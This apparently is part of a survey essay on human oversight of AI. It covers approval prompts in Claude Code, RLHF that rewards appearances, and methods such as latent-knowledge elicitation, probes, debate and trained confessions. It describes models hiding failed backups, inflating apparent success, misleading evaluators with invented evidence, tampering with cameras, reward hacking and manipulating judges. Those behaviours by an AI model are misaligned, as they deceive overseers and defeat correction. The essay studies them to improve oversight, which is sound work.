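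Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study covers one company's models, mostly in software development, where results are relatively easy to test. Claude classified the reasons for stopping and the difficulty of tasks, so its errors could affect the figures.

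People pay much less attention to routine requests for permission. Claude Code's original default settings required approval for every file change and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A fixed rule triggered these requests, so a request did not mean that Claude had detected a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. By contrast, they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

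Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% figure does not prove that users were careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

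An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic used the results to support making this check the default for many users in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

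When the check blocks an action under the new default, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The remaining requests should be more informative, since many follow a block, but Anthropic has not reported whether users examine them more carefully.

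## What happens when people correct a system by what they can see?

How people correct a system's later decisions depends on whether they can find the fault. A shop owner whose program orders 20 units too many can look for the line that adds 20, delete it and leave the rest of the program alone. She can then read the edited program to confirm that the fault is gone.

Designers usually correct a learned model by having people judge its outputs and then adjusting its parameters until people judge the outputs more favourably. The correction can only be as good as those judgements, which depend on what people can see.

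Suppose the shop's program were a learned model, and the owner scored it every evening by how little stock was left on the shelf. A perfect program would get the same score as one that orders 20 units too few, or even one that orders nothing. Training on these scores would stop the model from ordering too much without teaching it the right amount to order.

An overseer who judges by what she can see could also misjudge a fixed rule, but a mistaken edit to that rule does only what she wrote. Training tries many behaviours and keeps whichever she scores highest, so it is likely to find the ones she overrates.

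### From comparisons to a training signal

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each output. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. They use the reward model's scores because training requires far more judgements than people could supply.

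The standard method assumes that people usually choose the better output but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the two are close. If *G*(A) and *G*(B) are the values of two outputs to the evaluator, she chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*G*(A) − *G*(B)))),

where *β* measures how reliably she chooses the better one. With *β* at 1, she prefers an output worth 1 more about 73% of the time. The reward model reasons backwards, so if people choose A over B 73% of the time, it infers that A is worth 1 more. Enough comparisons reveal every difference in value. They cannot reveal whether all the values should be 100 higher, but that would not change which behaviour is best.

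In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that this reasoning assumes the evaluator sees everything that affects the value, which is often untrue. For example, users may rate a chatbot's answers without opening the web pages it read. Such an evaluator has to guess what happened from what she can see, and she compares the values she expects given that guess. The reward model then learns how good the work looks to her, and training makes the work look as good as possible. The same problem affects methods that skip the reward model and train the system directly on people's comparisons.

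### A failed backup that looks like a success

Suppose an AI assistant backs up a shop's records every night, and the backup works 80% of the time. A working backup is worth 10 to the owner. A failure she knows about is worth 0, because she can run the backup again, and one she does not know about is worth −20, because she may one day need the missing records. She judges the assistant by a log that shows errors only if the assistant reports them.

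An assistant that reports its failures is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 a night, while one that hides them is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But if the owner counts every clean log as a success, the one that hides failures appears to be worth 10, so training favours hiding them.

She might instead suspect that one in five clean logs comes from a failed backup. She then values a clean log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, whichever assistant produced it. This hurts the honest assistant too, because she undervalues its real successes. Suppose the honest assistant can prove that a backup worked by sending her a long test report, which takes reading time worth 1 to her.

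| What the assistant does | Real value | Value if she trusts clean logs | Value if she suspects one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Hides failures | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Reports failures and proves successes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

An assistant trained on a trusting owner's feedback learns to hide failures. If the owner is suspicious, it learns to send her proof every time, although she would be better off if it reported failures and otherwise left her alone.

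### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define both problems in terms of the evaluator's errors. The overestimation error of a behaviour is the average amount by which she overvalues what happened, counting cases she does not overvalue as zero. The underestimation error is the corresponding average for cases she undervalues. It follows that

apparent value = real value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

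A system shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than under some reference behaviour. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and real value are both lower. The assistant that hides failures shows deceptive inflation when the owner is trusting, because she overvalues its work by 6 a night on average. The assistant that proves its successes shows overjustification when she is suspicious, because it removes an underestimation error of 4.8 but lowers the real value by 0.8.

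Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF settles on a behaviour that looks best but isn't, it must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. They compare the trained system's behaviour with one that really is best but does not look it. The trained system's behaviour has a lower real value but a higher apparent value, so either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

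The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log. It does not show how often training goes wrong or by how much. "Deceptive" does not imply intention here, since the definition refers only to the evaluator's errors and the score.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would avoid the problem by valuing the two assistants' clean logs differently, and would reach the correct averages of 8 and 4. Lang and colleagues regard such an evaluator as unrealistic, and an owner who already knew which assistant hid its failures would have little need for the log.

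An evaluator's suspicion can also push a system to attempt work it should not. In one of Lang and colleagues' simulated tests, a system has installed one piece of software and can either stop or try to install another. Stopping is worth 1. Trying succeeds only 10% of the time and is worth −2.5 on average. But when the log shows only the first installation, the evaluator is 90% sure that the system has hidden a failed attempt at the second. She therefore rates stopping below failing openly, and training produces a system that keeps trying.

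### Allowing for what the evaluator cannot see

Part of the problem is that the reward model is designed as if the evaluator sees everything. If designers know what she believes when she sees each log, they can account for those beliefs in training. Whether the system then learns the right objective depends on how much information her feedback contains about it.

In the backup example, the suspicious owner values a clean log at 4, compared with 0 for an admitted failure. If *x* is the value of an unproven success and *y* the value of a hidden failure, the designers know that

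0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 4.

The true values, 10 and −20, fit this equation, but so do 4 and 4. The assistant should report its failures if the true values are used, but with 4 and 4, hiding them would earn 4 a night and reporting them only 3.2. More feedback on clean logs would not show which pair is right, because an owner with either pair would make the same choices.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the evaluator's feedback leaves undetermined. It is the set of changes to the values that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce and that average out to zero under her beliefs, whatever log she sees. If the only such change is zero, her feedback determines the values up to a constant.

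Other feedback can sometimes remove the ambiguity. The owner values a proven success at 9. If the designers know that proof lowers the value of a success to her by 1, they can work out that a success without proof is worth 10, and therefore that a hidden failure must be worth −20. The ambiguity disappears for a similar reason in one of Lang and colleagues' examples. There, the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, so the designers can use feedback on some logs to work out what feedback on others leaves open.

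Researchers compared ordinary RLHF with training that allowed for the evaluator's limited view, using a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. The other method found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback in that setting was still ambiguous. In the fourth setting, the feedback also remained ambiguous, and the system still hid its failures.

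The designers do not have to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values. If the designers thought the owner suspected that one clean log in four concealed a failure, instead of one in five, they would put the value of a hidden failure at −14, which is wrong but still low enough for the assistant to report its failures.

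Finding out what evaluators believe is the harder part. Their beliefs differ, and nobody has beliefs about everything a complex system might have done. When ambiguity remains, allowing for the evaluator's view can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring it. As alternatives, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgements with a few by people who have seen everything, and letting evaluators question the system about what they missed.

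### Why an ideal assistant might still hide something

These failures occur because the system optimises how its work looks. A system that optimised the human's actual payoff would often do the opposite. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs a program on a computer with error logging switched off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, she does best not to run it and earns 0. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked and earns ½ on average, so the best assistant reveals its own errors.

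Emmons and colleagues show that even such an assistant can hide things from the human. As in Garber and colleagues' game, both sides share a payoff and each may see only part of the situation, but here only the human knows her preferences. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have given her more information and had the same effects on everything else. "More information" means that she could have produced the poorer observation from the richer one, by deleting or scrambling part of it, but not the other way round.

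An assistant may interfere with what a human sees in order to pass on something it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Six are available, but only two will work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If she sees the full list and picks at random, she has a one in three chance of picking one that works. If the assistant removes the other four, any version she picks will work, even if she doesn't know that the list has been edited.

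This can be reconciled with the standard result in decision theory that a person deciding alone never does worse by having more information, if the human knows the assistant's policy. She can then infer that every version on the short list will work, which she could not have inferred from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even when some of its individual actions do. Interference may leave the human less certain about the facts, but she need not hold false beliefs if she knows the assistant's policy, so they avoid calling it deception.

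The incentive also disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can simply tell the human which versions work. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to remain even in systems that can send text.

An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job, and she cares much more about whether a computer has a graphics processor than about the brand of its ordinary processor. If neither computer has a graphics processor, her choice reveals only her preference about brand. An assistant that will later choose computers for her could learn about the stronger preference by making one of them appear to have a graphics processor. This is harder to defend than shortening a list, because the assistant shows her something false.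 The incentive remains even if the assistant can send her any message, but it disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences.

The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes mistakes according to the same formula RLHF uses for comparisons.

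| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Full page | 1 or 7 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |

The assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary. The gain comes entirely from the assumption that people choose carelessly when the stakes are low, and the summary hides how low they sometimes are. Emmons and colleagues attribute the gain partly to long pages being easier to misread, but the calculation does not include length. They recommend testing other models of human choice and testing the theory on people.

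Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much an assistant should hide from a human. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. She sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them and can remove products from her view. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid made the outcome worse. As it gained private information, hiding more products improved the outcome, but only up to a point, because the human could no longer use what she knew about the hidden products. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by leaving her only one product, in effect making the choice for her.

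An overseer who discovers that this assistant has withheld something cannot conclude that its objective is wrong, just as with Garber and colleagues' assistant. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they have filtered what a person sees and let her switch the filter off. In the software example, a note such as "four incompatible versions hidden" would take almost no effort to add and would remove most of the doubt.

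### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, now long out of date, with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

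The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

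Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The outputs covered 250 questions for each task. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
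|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were barely more correct, but people approved more of them. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Laziness does not seem to explain this, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

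In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's claim that its result came from ordinary training practice. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

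The model in training also saw very little of each passage, because the code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. According to a check Chandna and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

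Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up test leaves this uncertain. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference. The pattern they looked for is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim. A model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would support the claim without fitting the pattern.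 Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three setups.

Another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But the readers in their study had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it represented. The original paper also did not mention that the passage was missing.

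The finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. The dispute is over whether normal training would produce such models. The experiment is better evidence for Lang and colleagues' more limited point that if a reward cannot depend on the facts, it can only depend on appearances, and a model trained on it may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. When the reward model could read the passage, answering correctly was an effective way to earn a higher score.

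Neither experiment used a current model, since even Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Anthropic says that frontier models are known to exploit biases in reward models, and that this contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That supports the general concern but does not measure how often people approve wrong answers as a result. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems trained on ratings from their own users have already misled people. They distinguish these ratings from feedback by paid evaluators, whom a developer can give the relevant documents and enough time to read them.

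## How can a system be made to disclose what it knows?

An overseer who judges a system by appearances often lacks facts that the system has. The assistant that hid its failed backups had received the error messages, and the owner would have judged it correctly if she had seen them too. Researchers have tried four ways to get at such facts: using a model simple enough to read, finding out what a complex model represents internally, having two models argue in front of the overseer, and getting a model to report on itself.

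| Response | What the overseer learns | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models | The whole rule | A simple rule predicts well enough | Effort to build, and perhaps accuracy |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Facts the model represents but does not report | Researchers can tell those facts apart from what people would believe | Examples with known answers, and usually access to the model's internals |
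| Debate | Flaws that an opponent can find | A true claim is easier to defend than a false one | Extra computing and the judge's time |
| Self-reports and visible reasoning | Faults the model can identify, and steps it writes down | Honesty is the easiest way to score well, and hard tasks require written steps | Extra training and constant monitoring |

### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should make serious decisions with models they can read. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predict rearrest equally well.

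COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With a model that has only three rules, a judge could check the rules against the file herself.

People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for it, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people made better adjustments once they knew which facts an algorithm had used.

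Many developers keep a complex model and add an "explanation", a second model that approximates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it could then replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the overseer cannot tell which cases those are.

Even when a simple model closely matches a system's outputs, it does not show how the system produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. Explanations of image classifiers can be even less informative, since a map of the pixels a classifier relied on may look almost the same whether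 it is meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "flute".

### Does a readable model predict less well?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. When the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or number of arrests, she finds little difference between simple and complex models. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed data problems that they could then correct. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision, and says that most people do not even try to build a readable model.

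This argument is strong for risk scores and probably for the shop's ordering program, but weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that some application might need a complete black box, although she had not come across one. Her evidence also predates today's language models, and nobody has written a short list of rules that could match their performance.

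Vendors have another reason to resist, since a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can apply. Someone who can read a rule still can't tell from it whether the data it uses are accurate, as with the reorder program and the missing tea.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong prediction, and notes that earlier experiments had not found that explanations reduce it. Forcing people to engage more thoughtfully with an explanation can reduce overreliance.

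*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how explanations affect people's responses to correct and wrong AI advice. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore improved decisions by making people more willing to accept good advice, and there is no sign that they made bad advice easier to spot.

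A contrastive explanation compares the system's choice with the one the person would probably have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people overrelied on the system about as much with these as with ordinary explanations. Earlier research had found that people resist wrong advice better if they decide before seeing the explanation. Contrastive explanations seemed to remove that advantage, possibly because an argument aimed at someone's own choice is more persuasive.

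### The diamond and the camera

A large neural network doesn't contain a short rule that an overseer can read, but it may still represent the fact the overseer needs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera's images and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly.

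Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might produce a perfect-looking video by replacing the diamond with a fake, or by tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in cases they cannot follow.

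Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter: a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reading the plan.

| Case | Diamond | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, used in training | There | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
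| Clumsy theft, used in training | Gone | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Undetectable tampering, after training | Gone | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

When people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so the training score cannot favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. When people make mistakes, the score favours the human simulator. If they label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

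More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Translation may also be difficult in itself. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor might store what is at each point in space. That translation is easy to write down, but a real network may represent the world in ways that nobody knows how to translate.

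Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any training strategy for which they could describe a plausible failure. Their argument shows that training might produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the same two reporters. It proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, each labelled, and then asking for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator that was absent from its training.

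### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small program that tries to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*))),

where the *a*s are activations, and researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit statements whose truth they already know.

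In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested probes on them. They measured how reliably the probes' scores and the models' own outputs separated right answers from wrong ones, with and without the name. The models' outputs were less reliable when "Bob" appeared, and the best probe recovered 89% of that loss, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The harder questions are the more relevant test because an overseer needs a probe for questions she cannot answer herself.

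The task was easier with models trained to fail on cue than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew the right answers and had good reason to think the models represented them. If an overseer's labels contain mistakes, a probe can learn to predict her beliefs rather than the right answers, as the human simulator does. More recent work still relies on such models. *MechELK* (2026), for example, includes quirky models among its benchmarks.

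Newer methods produce answers in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes decoders, which are separate models trained to interpret another model's activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model itself, so the persona can draw on the same internal states when reporting on them.

Some methods work without access to a model's activations, which an outside auditor may not have. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique for eliciting the fact was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

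Whether a model can be made to disclose a hidden behaviour depends partly on how it learned the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave each copy of a model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Copies that learned the behaviour from invented documents disclosed it more readily than copies that learned it from example conversations. Further training against disclosure made it rarer. A developer who tests a method only on models that disclose readily will overestimate how well it works.

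Models also confess to things they have not learned to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that one model falsely confessed to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two others. Suppose one model in ten has a trait, and models with the trait admit it 80% of the time. Then only 31% of confessions are true if models without the trait falsely confess 20% of the time, and 78% are true if they do so 2.5% of the time.

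### Arguing before a judge who has not read the text

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a wrong answer unaided, because the opposing model has an incentive to point it out.

Suppose one model writes a long program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result. The writer defends the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without reading the program.

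*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate under a deliberate information asymmetry. The debaters could read a long text, while the judge had to answer a question about the text from their arguments alone. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. With the stronger judges, accuracy under debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge who could read the text.

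Selecting debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, but doing the same for consultants made judges less accurate. This was because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge when the persuader has an opponent.

Debate succeeds in such tests partly because the debaters can quote text that the judge cannot look up. When the judge can read everything, debate's advantage over consultancy is smaller and less consistent. Debate is therefore more useful to an overseer who lacks the facts, but only if both debaters have them. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same text. If one system has a fact that its opponent cannot obtain, the opponent cannot expose a lie about it.

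### Later tests with people and with weaker models

People who judge a debate often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. The fall was steeper, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the consultant argued against what they already believed.

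*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The debaters had greater ability but no private text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The title's claim is stronger than these figures support. Guessing would give 50%, and with an average of about 100 people per condition, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain could have come from people giving up false beliefs without forming true ones. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result of 65.3%.

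Results varied widely when language models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among several copies of the same model did not help, because the copies tended to converge on the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong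 answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique achieved almost all of this reduction, so a developer could skip further rounds. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before relying on a critic.

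### Training with a critic

If a critic helps a judge notice wrong answers, it might also prevent a model from learning to please the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A model answered each problem, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received the remaining share, so if the solver won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

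Without the critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell, because the solver was learning to exploit the judge's errors. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which was only slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability mattered more than the higher peak, because developers who do not have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

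The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but such a limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training a model to debate will probably teach it to manipulate the judge. The experiment needed problems with known answers to measure what was happening, and it does not show how debate training would work on open-ended tasks.

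### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by making its argument impossible to check. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that this is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot show which one without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is the product of two large enough primes.

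*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and state whether it is too high or too low, and it earns more the further off the estimate was.

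Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that claim in the same way, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The guarantee requires that an honest prover can answer every smaller question correctly and that the human judges the final, simplest questions correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*.

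A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is fairly stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4. An argument with ten necessary steps has a *ρ* of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of division. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument, compared with a maximum of 1 in a single round.

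The protocol rejects a true claim if every workable argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as an error on the side of safety, but the rule would exclude many correct proofs that fail if a single step is wrong. Each additional smaller claim also multiplies the estimator's computation by more than eight. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in the main theorem's definition of stability. The result is mathematical, so it is not yet known whether ordinary training would produce debaters that behave as the theorem requires.

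### Training a model to confess

Debate needs an opponent that can find the fault, but a model that cheated may be able to supply the evidence itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the score for the main answer.

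*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model should not cheat on the confession too. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a denial.

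OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to write sentences of the wrong length and put the required number in brackets after them. The judge became less and less accurate about the main answers, but the confessions improved until the model disclosed nearly all the violations in them.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The share of violations that went unreported would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

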